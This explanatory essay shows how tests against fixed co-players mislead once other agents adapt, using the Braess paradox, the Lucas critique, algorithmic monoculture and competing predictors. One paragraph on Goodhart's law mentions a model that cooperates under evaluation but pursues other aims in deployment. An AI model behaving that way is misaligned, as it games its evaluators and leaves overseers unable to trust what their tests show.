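# Why proxy objectives tested against fixed co-players fail once other agents adapt

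## What a test against fixed co-players measures

A proxy objective is a measurable quantity that a designer optimises or scores in place of the true objective, which is the outcome the designer wants. Designers use proxies because the true objective is often slow, expensive or impossible to measure directly. For example, a city may want a short average journey for all its drivers. The maker of a navigation app cannot optimise that average, so the app minimises each user's journey time. A co-player is any other person, firm or program whose behaviour affects the result, so the other drivers are that user's co-players.

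Before recommending a new route, the maker might send one car along it on an ordinary morning and compare its time with that of a car on the usual road. Everyone else drives as they usually would. This is a fixed-co-player test because the co-players' policies (their rules for acting in each situation) do not depend on the policy being tested. Fixed co-players can still react to what the tested policy does. Other drivers brake when the test car brakes, and a chess program with frozen settings answers every move. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) formalize this idea in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, a position paper on AI design. They define an evaluation as a distribution of test interactions paired with a scoring rule, and call it static if the distribution is fixed independently of the policy under evaluation. By that definition, a static test is still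 static after more numerous and more varied situations are added.

### The Braess network

The standard example of a misleading fixed test is a kind of road network that the German mathematician Dietrich Braess described in 1968. In a common version, 4,000 drivers travel from Start to End through either town A or town B. The road from Start to A is narrow and takes T/100 minutes, where T is the number of cars on it. The road from A to End is wide and takes 45 minutes regardless of traffic. The route through B has the same kinds of road in the opposite order, with 45 minutes from Start to B and T/100 minutes from B to End. Drivers split evenly, because if one route carried more cars, it would be slower and some drivers would switch. With 2,000 cars on each route, everyone needs 20 + 45 = 65 minutes.

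Now the city opens a shortcut from A to B that takes practically no time. One driver tries Start–A–B–End while the other 3,999 keep to their usual routes. Her trip takes about 40 minutes, 20 on each narrow road, which is 25 minutes less than before. Her car slows each of the 2,000 other drivers on the road from B to End by a hundredth of a minute, or 20 minutes in total. All drivers' total travel time therefore falls by about 5 minutes, so at this point the proxy and the true objective agree.

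The other drivers have the same choice. With 4,000 cars in the network, a narrow road never takes more than 40 minutes and a wide one always takes 45, so each driver does better by using both narrow roads, whatever the rest do. The shortcut is therefore every driver's best response, the policy that works best for an agent given what the others do. When all 4,000 take it, both narrow roads need 40 minutes and the journey lasts 80. Going back to an old route would take a driver 40 + 45 = 85 minutes, so nobody does. The drivers have reached an equilibrium (in full, a Nash equilibrium), which is a set of policies from which no agent gains by changing only its own. The test showed a gain of 25 minutes, but when every driver takes the shortcut, each journey is 15 minutes longer than it was before.

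The stages in between matter for anyone planning a larger trial. The figures below rest on the assumption that equal numbers of drivers switch from each of the two old routes.

| Drivers on the shortcut | Minutes by the shortcut | Minutes by an old route | Average for all drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 65 | 65.0 |
| 500 | 45 | 67.5 | 64.7 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 70 | 65.0 |
| 2,500 | 65 | 77.5 | 69.7 |
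| 4,000 | 80 | 85 (for a driver who goes back) | 80.0 |

A pilot with one driver in ten would still look good by either measure. Once more than 1,000 drivers use the road, the city's average travel time is worse than before it opened. Those drivers still take less than their old 65 minutes until there are 2,500 of them, and everyone else always has an incentive to switch.

The reversal depends on the amount of traffic. With 2,000 drivers on the same roads, the shortcut would cut everyone's journey from 55 minutes to 40. A lone tester would have saved 35 minutes, so the fixed test would overstate the benefit but correctly predict an improvement. *The Braess Paradox* (Nagurney and Nagurney, 2020) works through the original 1968 example, in which six vehicles each have a travel time of 83 before the new link opens and 92 afterwards, although the new path would take only 70 while empty. It cites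 a result by Pas and Principio that the loss occurs in that network only when demand is between 2.58 and 8.89 vehicles. Below that range everyone takes the new path and is better off, while above it nobody uses the new path.

Evidence from real streets is weak. Nagurney and Nagurney collect cases of the paradox in reverse, where traffic improved after a closure: a new street in Stuttgart, 42nd Street in New York on Earth Day 1990, and a tunnel in Seoul in 1999. Many of these accounts come from the popular press, and nobody held the number of drivers constant. On Earth Day, for example, some people may have chosen not to drive.

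Laboratory evidence is firmer. In *Choice of routes in congested traffic networks*, Rapoport, Kugler and colleagues (2009) paid people to choose routes repeatedly. With experience, the players converged on the equilibrium routes in the enlarged network, although their earnings fell sharply. One game had 18 players and 40 rounds. Adding a bridge between the two routes raises each player's equilibrium cost from 300 to 360, but by the game's cost formula, one player who crossed the bridge while the other 17 kept to the old routes would pay 190. On average, 14.82 of the 18 players took the bridge. In *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior*, Goodyear, Guo and Johari (2025) repeated the game with 18 copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model from 2024. The average number on the bridge ranged from 4.74 to 17.71, depending on how the prompt presented the history of play. A tester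 can therefore use the equilibrium to find where full adjustment would end, but a given set of co-players may stop well short of it.

### Response, adoption and drift

The other drivers in Braess's network changed by adopting the policy that the first driver had tested. They did not need to notice her, since each driver only compares the available routes and would have found the shortcut without her.

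A response is a change that co-players make because of what the tested agent does. If a shop cuts its prices, the shop across the street might respond by cutting its own or by doing something different to keep its customers, such as staying open longer. Drift is a change in co-players for reasons unrelated to the tested agent, as when fewer people drive in the morning because schools have closed for the summer.

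Trivedi and colleagues distinguish endogenous non-stationarity, where deploying an agent changes its environment because others adapt, from exogenous non-stationarity, such as seasonal variation. Drift is exogenous, while response is endogenous, as is adoption when deploying a policy means releasing it for others to use. Drift would have happened without the deployment, so it also appears in a comparison town where nobody deployed the policy, and a tester can account for it by running a fresh test. Records from before deployment contain no response to the policy, because it did not yet exist. The effect of adoption depends on the number of users, so a result at one level of uptake is a poor guide to another.

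A navigation app's effect on emissions can change as more drivers adopt it. In *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services*, Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024) simulated the morning peak in Florence, Milan and Rome, using routes from Google Maps, TomTom and other providers. They raised the share of cars following a given service from zero to 100 per cent in steps of ten, with ten random assignments of cars at each step. In heavy traffic, low uptake reduced carbon dioxide emissions. In Rome, the benefit from Google Maps peaked when 40 per cent of cars used it. At higher uptake, emissions rose to as much as 2.22 per cent above the level with no app, and with Bing Maps they rose to as much as 9.10 per cent above it. In Milan, however, Google Maps and the TomTom services still cut emissions by 19 to 22 per cent when every car followed them.

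The researchers requested routes based on typical traffic, so the simulated services never redirected cars away from jams that their own advice had caused. This isolates the effect of adoption, but it may overstate the harm from apps that reroute drivers in real time.

### The direct effect and the effect through others

A short formula separates what a fixed test measures from what it leaves out. Let θ stand for the setting of the tested policy, J for the outcome and π<sub>j</sub> for the policy of co-player j. Trivedi and colleagues apply the chain rule of calculus:

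$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta} = \left.\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta}\right|_{\text{others fixed}} + \sum_{j} \frac{\partial J}{\partial \pi_j}\cdot\frac{d\pi_j}{d\theta}$$

The left side is the total effect of a small change in policy on the outcome. The first term on the right is the direct effect, with the co-players held fixed. Each term in the sum multiplies one co-player's reaction to the change by the effect of that reaction on the outcome. A test against fixed co-players sets every reaction to zero, so it measures only the direct effect.

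Braess's network illustrates the arithmetic, with the first driver's journey time as the outcome. The direct effect is −25 minutes. Each of the other 3,999 drivers who moves to the shortcut starts using one narrow road he did not use before, which adds a hundredth of a minute to her journey. Together they add about 40 minutes, so the total effect is about +15 minutes. The "change in policy" here has to mean opening the shortcut to everybody, because her own decision to try it did not cause anyone else to switch.

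Economists use the same split for trials in markets. *Treatment Effects in Market Equilibrium* (2021) separates the direct effect, which compares treated with untreated people at fixed market prices, from the indirect effect, which comes from the price changes that the treatment causes. Their sum approximates the total effect to first order, so it is reliable for small changes but may be inaccurate for large ones. In the Braess case the sum is exact, because travel times rise linearly with traffic. The paper proposes estimating the indirect effect by adding small random price changes to an ordinary randomised trial. The indirect effect that a test against fixed co-players leaves out can therefore be estimated, at least where co-players affect each other through something as visible as a price.

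The second term in the formula can be beneficial as well as harmful. Consider two petrol stations that face each other. When one charges p above cost and the other q, the first sells 100 − 2p + q units a day and the second sells 100 − 2q + p. If both charge 33⅓ above cost, each earns about 2,222 a day, and neither can earn more by changing its price alone. The first owner tests a rise to 36. With the rival's price fixed, her profit falls to 2,208. But the rival's best response is to charge 34, which raises her profit to 2,232. The direct effect was −14 and the effect through the rival was +24, so the test led her to reject a change that would have raised her profit.

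The owner who moves first in this example is the leader in a Stackelberg game, in which the leader commits to a policy and the follower then best-responds. Researchers who train AI systems in pairs use the same structure. In *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games* (2019), the leader updates its policy using the total effect on its payoff, including the effect of the follower's best response, while the follower uses only the direct effect of its own policy. *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training* (2022) has the corresponding formula for the follower's reaction. It divides the effect of the leader's move on the follower's marginal payoff by the curvature of the follower's payoff around its best choice. For the petrol stations, these two numbers are 1 and 4, so the rival raises his price by a quarter of the owner's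 increase. A follower reacts strongly when the leader's move changes its incentives substantially and small departures from its old choice reduce its payoff only slightly.

### Over-optimisation without co-players

A proxy can also fail when no other agents are involved. Suppose a delivery firm wants to save fuel and scores routes by their length. Among the first few candidates, the shorter routes do use less fuel. But if the firm searches through thousands, the winner may be a steep farm track that uses more fuel than the main road. Length was a flawed proxy from the start, and the wider search was enough to make it fail, even with no other drivers on the road. This is ordinary over-optimisation, and a fixed test can reveal it if the testers measure fuel as well as distance.

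The same precaution does not help in the Braess case, because testers who recorded the average journey time of all 4,000 drivers alongside the first driver's own time would have seen both improve. Testers can tell the two failures apart by holding the co-players fixed and optimizing the proxy harder. If the true objective gets worse, the proxy itself is flawed, but if it gets worse only after the co-players are free to move, their adaptation is the cause. Both failures can occur at once. Cornacchia and colleagues included a TomTom service that takes fuel consumption into account, which is a better proxy for a city that cares about emissions, but emissions followed much the same pattern as with the other services when uptake rose.

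Trivedi and colleagues treat the distinction as less important. They argue that the most important cases of Goodhart's law (the tendency of a measure to lose its value once people optimise it) come from interaction between several actors, including some cases that seem to involve only one. For example, they count a model that cooperates under evaluation but pursues other aims in deployment as a strategic party gaming the evaluation. That description fits the model, but it doesn't cover the farm track, because a road doesn't act strategically.

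### Five views and what divides them

The Lucas critique, named after the economist Robert Lucas, is that a relationship measured under one set of rules reflects how people behaved under those rules, and may change when the rules do. The composition argument is that a policy can help each adopter but harm everyone once adoption is widespread, even if the designer predicted every individual's behaviour correctly. The learning argument concerns agents that keep adapting to each other, so that each one's environment changes as the others learn. It includes the claim that optimising against past behaviour can undermine itself. Supporters of retraining accept that deployment shifts the data and propose refitting the model on new data until both stabilise. Others would instead change the objective, using incentives that stay aligned as other agents adapt, such as tolls that keep drivers off the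 shortcut in Braess's paradox.

These views are compatible in principle, and much of the disagreement is about facts, such as how much and how quickly the other agents respond. A small response leaves the fixed test nearly right, and a slow one leaves it right for a while. People also disagree about whether mutual adaptation leads to a single resting point, to one of several, or to endless cycling. Two further questions for AI are whether today's agents adapt to each other in the way the theory assumes, and whether a test with adapting co-players would predict behavior in deployment any better.

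## The Lucas critique: measured relationships change when the rules do

By the early 1970s, economists advising governments compared policies by simulating them in large statistical models fitted to past economic data. These models forecast the next few quarters well. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Lucas accepted that record but argued that it gave no support to using the models to compare policies. The data came from people who had adapted to the old policy, and a new policy would give them reason to behave differently.

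### Decision rules and expected policy

The models had the form

$$y_{t+1} = F(y_t, x_t, \theta, \varepsilon_t)$$

where y<sub>t</sub> is the state of the economy in period t, x<sub>t</sub> contains outside influences such as government policy, and ε<sub>t</sub> is a random shock. The symbol θ stands for a list of fixed numbers that economists estimate from the data, such as the share of an extra pound of income that households spend. To evaluate a policy, they entered its future values of x and computed what followed. This works only if F and θ stay the same whatever the policy.

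Lucas objected that θ summarises people's decision rules, and that those rules depend on what people expect. A household's spending now depends partly on the income it expects, and a firm's decision to buy a machine depends partly on the prices and taxes it expects. If a new policy changes future income, prices or taxes, people who notice will change their rules. Anyone who holds θ fixed therefore assumes that expectations stay the same even when the policy has changed what people are trying to predict.

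A household that knows an income tax surcharge will end next year has little reason to cut its spending in proportion to this year's loss of income, so it spends a larger share of what remains. A forecaster who uses the old share will underestimate spending from the first quarter.

The simulations therefore tested policies against fixed co-players. The simulated households spent more after a tax cut, but they still reacted by the same rule as under the old policy.

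Lucas explained the models' good forecasts by pointing out that forecasters kept re-estimating their equations and adjusted the constants whenever recent errors ran in one direction. These habits make sense if θ drifts. A forecaster who corrects for the drift every quarter can predict the next quarter well, even though uncertainty about a policy's long-run results grows without limit.

### The Phillips curve

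*The Lucas Critique Revisited* (2013) traces the critique to an earlier argument by the economists Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps about the Phillips curve, the observed tendency of unemployment to be low when inflation is high. Many economists thought the curve meant that a government could lower unemployment by accepting higher inflation. Friedman and Phelps argued that a permanent rise in inflation would not change average unemployment.

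A simple version of their view is

$$u = u_n - a(\pi - \pi_e)$$

where u is the unemployment rate, π is inflation and π<sub>e</sub> is the inflation that people expect. When they expect correctly, unemployment equals u<sub>n</sub>. Each percentage point of unexpected inflation lowers it by a points. Let u<sub>n</sub> be 5 per cent and a be 0.5, and suppose that people have long expected inflation of 2 per cent.

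As long as they do, the formula reduces to u = 6 − 0.5π. An economist with data from those years would find this line and have no reason to include expectations, because they never varied. If the government then raises inflation to 6 per cent, unemployment at first falls to 3 per cent, as the line predicts. But workers and firms who see 6 per cent inflation year after year come to expect it and allow for it when they set wages and prices. Once π<sub>e</sub> reaches 6, unemployment is back at 5 per cent and inflation is still 6 per cent.

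| Stage | Inflation | Expected inflation | Unemployment | Unemployment by the old line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 2 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Inflation rises unexpectedly | 6 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Expectations catch up | 6 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Inflation returns to 2 before expectations do | 2 | 6 | 7 | 5 |

To hold unemployment at 3 per cent, the government would have to keep inflation four points above expectations, raising it from 6 per cent to 10 and then 14. Bringing inflation back down also does harm, as the last row shows.

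The true objective in this example is lasting low unemployment without higher inflation. The proxy objective is the unemployment rate that the fitted line gives for a chosen rate of inflation. A government that scored policies by the proxy would choose 6 per cent inflation, and its first results would confirm the choice. The co-players are the workers and firms, who change their behaviour in response to the government's policy as they learn about it.

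Lucas gave a reason why surprise inflation raises output at all. In his model, sellers work in many separate markets, and each sees the price of his own product but not the general price level. When his price rises, he cannot tell whether customers want more of his product or whether all prices are going up, so he attributes part of the rise to each cause. The share he attributes to his own market is

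$$\frac{\tau^2}{\sigma^2 + \tau^2}$$

where τ² is the variance of prices between markets and σ² is the variance of the general price level around what people expected. He raises output in proportion to this share.

The slope of the Phillips curve therefore depends on policy as well. If the two variances are equal, sellers attribute half of a price rise to their own market. If an erratic policy then triples σ², they attribute only a quarter to it, and the coefficient a in the simple formula would fall from 0.5 to 0.25, so unpredictable inflation makes the line flatter. A steady move to 6 per cent inflation shifts the line to u = 8 − 0.5π without changing its slope.

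### Earlier versions of the argument

Lucas claimed little originality. In 1938 the Norwegian economist Ragnar Frisch wrote a memorandum on Jan Tinbergen's statistical study of business cycles for the League of Nations. Hendry and Morgan (1995) published the memorandum in *Autonomy of Economic Relations*. Frisch called the study perhaps the most important advance in its field for years, but he objected that Tinbergen assumed his fitted relations were the same in nature as those of economic theory. Frisch wanted relations with "autonomy". A discussion in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning* explains the term as a feature, such as a parameter, that stays the same when other things change.

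Trygve Haavelmo illustrated the idea in 1944 with a car. On a flat, dry road, a driver can measure precisely how the car's top speed depends on the accelerator's position. That relationship is good enough for driving, but it may fail as soon as any part of the car changes, while the laws of friction and thermodynamics would still hold.

His economic example is closer to Lucas's argument. Suppose banks raise interest rates whenever firms borrow more than households save, and this excess borrowing also pushes prices up. Prices and interest rates would then rise together in the records. Bankers who concluded that higher rates cause inflation might cut rates to stop it. In Haavelmo's model, the cut would increase borrowing and make inflation worse. The recorded relationship held only because the banks were following their old policy.

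Lucas also credited Jacob Marschak, whose 1953 essay discussed the measurements that policy and prediction require. The essay appeared in a series from the Cowles Commission, an American research group that applied mathematics to economics. Heckman (1999), in *Causal Parameters and Policy Analysis in Economics*, traces the idea of "policy invariant" parameters to the group. Lucas added a worked account of why the parameters then in use were not invariant, with expectations as the main cause.

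Charles Goodhart, a British economist, had noticed the problem in practice. Central banks had set targets for money supply growth because of its past relationship with the rest of the economy, and the relationship then broke down. At a conference in Sydney in 1975, he remarked that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *Goodharts law* (2018) reproduces his later account, in which he calls the remark a humorous, throwaway line and refers readers to a 1984 reprint, *Problems of Monetary Management*.

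Goodhart acknowledged that the oil shock and the property boom and bust of 1973–74 would have disturbed many relationships anyway. But he was struck that the breakdowns seemed most extreme for the measures the authorities had chosen as targets, which suggests a response to the targeting as well as drift. Chance may account for part of this pattern, because central banks would tend to choose the measures with the best past fit, and an unusually good fit often gets worse even without targeting.

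### Estimating what stays the same

Lucas's remedy starts by treating policy as a rule with settings λ rather than a list of arbitrary future values. People's behaviour depends on the rule, so the behavioural parameters θ become θ(λ). Changing λ therefore has a direct effect through the policy variables and an indirect effect through changes in people's behaviour.

To find θ(λ), supporters of the remedy first estimate people's preferences, the available technology and the constraints on choice, which they expect the policy not to change. They then work out what people would do under the new rule, given these. In the Phillips curve example, Lucas expected sellers' willingness to shift work and sales between periods to be fairly stable, because it depends on their tastes and on how well goods keep. He did not expect the share of a price rise that sellers attribute to their own market to be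 stable.

The American investment tax credit, for example, let firms deduct part of the price of new equipment from their taxes. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated its effect assuming that every credit was permanent. But a government that uses the credit to fight recessions wants firms to see it as temporary, so that they buy equipment sooner.

Lucas supposed that firms know the odds. Let p be the chance that a credit now in force will still be in force next year, and q the chance that a credit now absent will be in force next year. When the credit comes on, the amount of capital that firms want rises in proportion to

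$$1 + r + (q - p)(1 - \delta)$$

where r is the yearly cost of capital and δ is the share of a machine that wears out each year. The last term reflects resale value. If the credit lapses, new machines go back to full price next year, and whatever is left of a machine bought at a discount gains in value. A firm that expects this has a strong reason to buy now.

With r = 0.14 and δ = 0.15, the expression equals 0.29 for an unexpected permanent credit (p = 1, q = 0). For a credit that lasts one year and is then absent for five years on average (p = 0, q = 0.2), it equals 1.31, about 4.5 times as much. For a credit that alternates on and off every year, it is about 7 times the value for the permanent credit. These figures assume that firms adjust fully within a year, and Lucas thought that a more realistic delay would probably lower the 4.5 somewhat. Even so, the standard estimate would be several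 times too small. The possibility of a credit also affects investment when none is in force, because firms postpone buying machines if they expect them to become cheaper.

A less demanding version of the remedy keeps an existing model and changes only how people in it form expectations. *Rational expectations and policy evaluation in macroeconometric models* did this with two American models, one from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, and simulated different constant rates of money growth.

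Both versions work only if people know the rule. If a government makes a series of unexplained decisions, people learn the new pattern only gradually, and Lucas thought nobody could predict their behaviour in the meantime. He concluded that policymakers who want to forecast citizens' responses "must take the latter into their confidence". The remedy is therefore less useful to a designer who wants to keep a policy secret, or whose policy is too new for anyone to have formed expectations about it.

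### How far the argument reaches

Lucas wrote that any change in policy will systematically alter the structure of econometric models, and that policy comparisons based on them were invalid. His reasoning shows that an analyst cannot assume the structure will stay the same, but it does not show how much it will change, and the size of the change varies greatly across his own examples. If a household receives a constant, permanent addition to its income, the old consumption formula underestimates the rise in spending at first but approaches the right answer over time. If the addition grows every year, the error never disappears. Whether real policy changes, especially modest ones, alter behaviour enough to matter is an empirical question.

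The size of the response also matters when choosing a method, because a structural model has its own errors, which may exceed the error from ignoring a small response. Heckman judged the record of structural models to be mixed at best. He wrote that by 1999 economic data had yielded few stable structural parameters, and that many economists did not find the estimates credible.

Parameters assumed to be deep, such as preferences, may also shift with policy. Castañeda and Guerrero (2019), in *The Importance of Social and Government Learning in Ex Ante Policy Evaluation*, give the example of a new fuel tax. Drivers buy less fuel because it costs more. They may also read the tax as a sign of hard times and save more, which is the kind of change Lucas had in mind. But the tax might also change their preferences by making them care more about the environment. Or resentment might spread from person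 to person until many join a boycott. A model with fixed preferences would miss both the new concern for the environment and the boycott.

Structuralists reply that a parameter only has to stay roughly constant under the policy being analysed, not under every conceivable change. Haavelmo had already treated autonomy as a matter of degree, since a more basic relation may lie beneath any given one. If preferences do change, Castañeda and Guerrero propose modelling the process that changes them, such as the spread of a social norm. They illustrate this with a simulated government whose officials learn how much corruption others tolerate. They accept that the social mechanism itself must then be stable to some extent, so the analyst still has to assume invariance, but at a deeper level.

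Giving up structural models does not remove this difficulty. Heckman describes a rival school that looks for natural experiments, events that change a policy for some people and not others almost at random. Its results are easier to check, but they concern existing policies, and he reports that the school considers it impossible to predict the effects of untried ones. Anyone who does predict those effects has to assume that something carries over from the old policy.

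Lucas's reasoning can also be used against his own remedy, an objection that Grossman's *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy* credits to the economists Cooley, LeRoy and Raymon. If people forecast as well as Lucas assumed, they should also foresee that the government may change its rule, and their behaviour under the old rule will already reflect that possibility. Comparing two rules as if each would last forever ignores this. Grossman proposes modelling the government's choice of policy as well, which can improve forecasts. But the more completely a model explains that choice, the less room it leaves for advising the government.

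## The composition argument: what helps one adopter can harm everyone

Lucas's argument depends on people noticing a new policy and changing their behaviour in response. The composition argument requires only that other people adopt the same method. It is named after the fallacy of composition, the mistake of concluding that whatever is true of each member of a group must be true of the group as a whole. Here the mistake is to conclude that because a method helps any one person who adopts it, it would help everyone if all adopted it.

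### One adopter and many

Let u(x, s) be the outcome for one person when a share s of the population uses a new method, with x = 1 if that person uses it and x = 0 if not. A fixed-co-player test measures u(1, 0) − u(0, 0). Someone deciding whether to release the method to everybody needs u(1, 1) − u(0, 0), which is

$$[u(1,0) - u(0,0)] + [u(1,1) - u(1,0)]$$

The second bracket is the effect on one user when everyone else uses the method too. An experiment with a single user can't measure this effect.

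In a large population, one user barely affects anyone else. Nobody responds to her, so a test against fixed co-players correctly predicts her gain, and repeating it more carefully would give the same result. The mistake is to then apply that result to general adoption.

A larger trial can repeat the mistake if it compares users with non-users in the same population, because it then measures u(1, s) − u(0, s). In Braess's road network, this comparison favours the shortcut at every level of uptake, even when all drivers use it and are worse off than before it opened. Evaluators of job-search programmes face a similar problem if participants take vacancies that other applicants would have filled. Measuring the effect of general adoption requires comparing whole populations, such as towns with different levels of uptake.

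The second bracket can also be positive. A messaging app is useless to its only user, so a test with one user would miss nearly all of its value.

### Failures that need no adversary

In *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, Manheim (2019) lists five ways that agents optimising separate metrics can defeat their own goals through their effects on each other. Three involve an opponent, who exploits gaps in the victim's model (adversarial optimisation), feeds the victim false or selected evidence (input spoofing), or takes control of the system the victim runs on (goal co-option). The other two, accidental steering and coordination failure, need no opponent and can occur among agents whose goals are compatible.

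In accidental steering, several agents together push a system into a state that at least one of them did not anticipate. In one of Manheim's models, each agent i raises its own metric x<sub>i</sub>, and the goal G depends on the total:

$$G = \begin{cases} a + \sum x_i & \text{if } \sum x_i \le T \\ a - \sum x_i & \text{if } \sum x_i > T \end{cases}$$

Manheim's example is overfishing, where fishers in each region see only their local catch but the fish population collapses once the total catch passes a threshold. Suppose that a is 100, T is 60, and each of 100 villages can land one extra boatload. A village that tried this alone would find an improvement, because G would rise to 101. G would reach 160 if 60 villages did it, but would fall to 39 with the sixty-first and to zero with all 100.

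Coordination failure includes wasteful competition for a fixed resource. In Manheim's model, agents bid for the resource, and each receives a share equal to its bid divided by the sum of all bids. Suppose ten research groups each spend a week a year on grant applications, and a fund divides its money among them in proportion to the time spent. Each group gets 10 per cent. If one group doubles its time and the others do not, its share rises to 2/11, or about 18 per cent. If all ten double their time, each still gets 10 per cent but loses another week of research.

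Manheim also cites two pricing programs on Amazon that raised the price of a biology book to tens of millions of dollars. The programs drove the price up by reacting to each other, so this case is closer to response than to adoption. His models show how such failures can happen without bad intent, but they don't estimate how often. He described the failures seen by 2019 as minimally disruptive.

### A shared hiring algorithm

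Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. Critics often compare it to planting a single crop, since one flaw could harm everyone at once. They also worry that an applicant the algorithm ranks low will be rejected everywhere. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that the average quality of decisions can fall even in normal conditions and when the algorithm is more accurate than each firm's own judgement.

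In their main model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. A candidate is worth the same to either firm, but neither can observe that value. Each firm chooses between a ranking by its own recruiter and one from a software vendor. Both rankings contain errors, but the vendor's is more accurate. The two recruiters err independently, but if both firms use the vendor, they get the same list. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available on its list. The true objective is the total value of the two hires, and the proxy is how well a ranking serves one firm that uses it.

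One of the error models they use is the Mallows model, in which a ranking becomes less likely by a factor of φ for each pair of candidates it puts in the wrong order. A larger φ means a more accurate ranking. In an example with three candidates, only the best is worth much to a firm, and φ is 2 for the recruiters and 2.2 for the algorithm. A recruiter puts the best candidate first 57 per cent of the time, and the algorithm does so 60 per cent of the time. The table gives a firm's chance of hiring the best candidate, in per cent.

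| | Rival uses its recruiter | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its recruiter | 44.2 | 43.1 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 46.3 | 43.8 |

Each firm is more likely to hire the best candidate if it uses the algorithm, whatever its rival does, so both adopt it. Each then has a 43.8 per cent chance, compared with 44.2 when both relied on recruiters. A firm that tested the algorithm while its rival kept its recruiter would have measured a gain of 2.1 percentage points. The true objective, the chance that either firm hires the best candidate, would also have improved in that test, from 88.4 to 89.4 per cent. It falls to 87.6 when both adopt.

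The loss comes from the firm that hires second. If both firms use the vendor's list, the second firm takes the second name. When the algorithm has mistakenly put the best candidate last, neither firm hires her. With separate rankings, one recruiter might still pick her even if the other ranked her last. If the algorithm were only as accurate as a recruiter, two firms sharing its list would miss the best candidate 14.3 per cent of the time, compared with 11.6 per cent for two firms with separate recruiters. Both firms gain from sharing the algorithm only if it is accurate enough to make up for this difference.

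Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that in the Mallows model, for any level of recruiter accuracy, there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms will adopt even though it leaves both worse off. The proof starts with an algorithm only as accurate as a recruiter and improves it until a firm whose rival uses the algorithm would do equally well with the algorithm or a recruiter. At that point, when both firms use the algorithm, each does only as well as it would by using a recruiter against a rival with the algorithm. But a firm with a recruiter does better if its rival also uses one, because a less accurate rival more often leaves the best candidate available, so both firms would be better off with recruiters. A slight further improvement makes the algorithm strictly better for each firm to choose, but both are still worse off than if they both used recruiters.

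The loss is small in the calculated cases. With three firms, four candidates, and φ equal to 1.75 for recruiters and 2 for the algorithm, each firm's expected value is about 0.551 when all adopt the algorithm and 0.552 when none do. In a two-firm case with a different error model, adoption reduces the total by about 4 per cent. The harm also occurs only when the algorithm's advantage over a recruiter falls within a certain range. In the three-candidate example above, φ for the algorithm must lie between about 2.13 and 2.31. Below that range, the firms do not both settle on the algorithm, and above it both gain from using it.

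The problem disappears under some models of ranking errors. The Plackett–Luce model builds a ranking by picking candidates one at a time, with better candidates more likely to be picked first. Under this model, a separate ranking has no advantage over an equally accurate shared one. With 15 candidates and another common error distribution, sharing can even be better. Kleinberg and Raghavan therefore claim only that monoculture can lower quality under natural conditions. They add that the effect may be hard to notice because it involves no sudden failure.

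### Better predictors and competing providers

Firms can also become alike without buying the same product. *Improved Bayes Risk Can Yield Reduced Social Welfare Under Competition* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and colleagues, 2023) models providers that compete for users by making predictions. It measures the quality of the available information by the Bayes risk, the lowest error rate that any single predictor could achieve with that information. In this model, a lower Bayes risk can leave users worse off.

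Their simplest example has three providers, which could be podcast apps. Suppose that 60 per cent of listeners want news and 40 per cent want comedy, and the apps cannot tell them apart. A single app would do best to recommend news to everyone and would be wrong for 40 per cent of listeners, so the Bayes risk is 0.4. But listeners can switch to an app that suits them, and each provider wants as many listeners as possible. In equilibrium, two apps recommend news and one recommends comedy, so every listener can find a suitable app. The comedy app attracts 40 per cent of listeners, more than the third it would get by copying the others.

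Now all three apps learn each listener's age group. Half of the listeners are young, and 60 per cent of these want comedy. Among the older half, 80 per cent want news. The Bayes risk, the lowest error rate a single app could achieve, falls from 0.4 to 0.3. The apps still divide the young listeners between them, but an app that recommended comedy to the older listeners would attract only 20 per cent of that group, instead of the third it gets by recommending news. All three therefore recommend news to older listeners. Older comedy fans, a tenth of all listeners, no longer have a suitable app, so the share of listeners with a bad recommendation rises from zero to 0.1 despite the lower Bayes risk.

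Jagadeesan and colleagues derived a rule for m equally popular providers and two possible answers. Let α be the share of a group that wants the less common answer. If α is above 1/m, some provider offers that answer and everyone in the group is satisfied. If α is below 1/m, no provider offers it and that share of the group loses out. As information about a group improves and α falls past 1/m, the loss jumps from zero to almost 1/m, then declines towards zero as α shrinks further. Very good information therefore does little harm, and fewer than one user in m ever loses out. With two equally popular providers there is no reversal, because α cannot exceed one half.

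They also ran simulations in which 50,000 small photographs stood in for users, and competing providers classified each photograph as one of two types. In each simulation, all the providers built their predictors on features from the same image-recognition network, and the researchers tested five networks of different quality. With five or eight providers, users did better when the features came from AlexNet, an early network, than when they came from ResNet50, which had a lower Bayes risk. With three or four providers, users did better with ResNet50. Ranking the networks by their accuracy in isolation would not have shown that the better network for users depends on the number of competitors.

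The result combines adoption with response, because every provider receives the better information and then chooses its predictions in light of what the others offer. It depends on users being able to tell, at least roughly, which provider is right for them. This is plausible for podcasts, but a patient who gets different answers from three diagnostic apps may not know which to believe, and would then gain less from their variety. The model leaves out prices and assumes that all providers receive the improvement together.

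### How much a shared method can cost

Jon Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) left open how large the loss from a shared hiring algorithm could be. In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) bound the loss for a more general model, with any number of firms and any mixture of shared and private rankings. They prove that the price of anarchy, the ratio of the best achievable total welfare to the welfare of the worst equilibrium, is at most 2. In the three-candidate example, total welfare is highest when only one firm adopts the algorithm, and the ratio is 89.4/87.6, or about 1.02.

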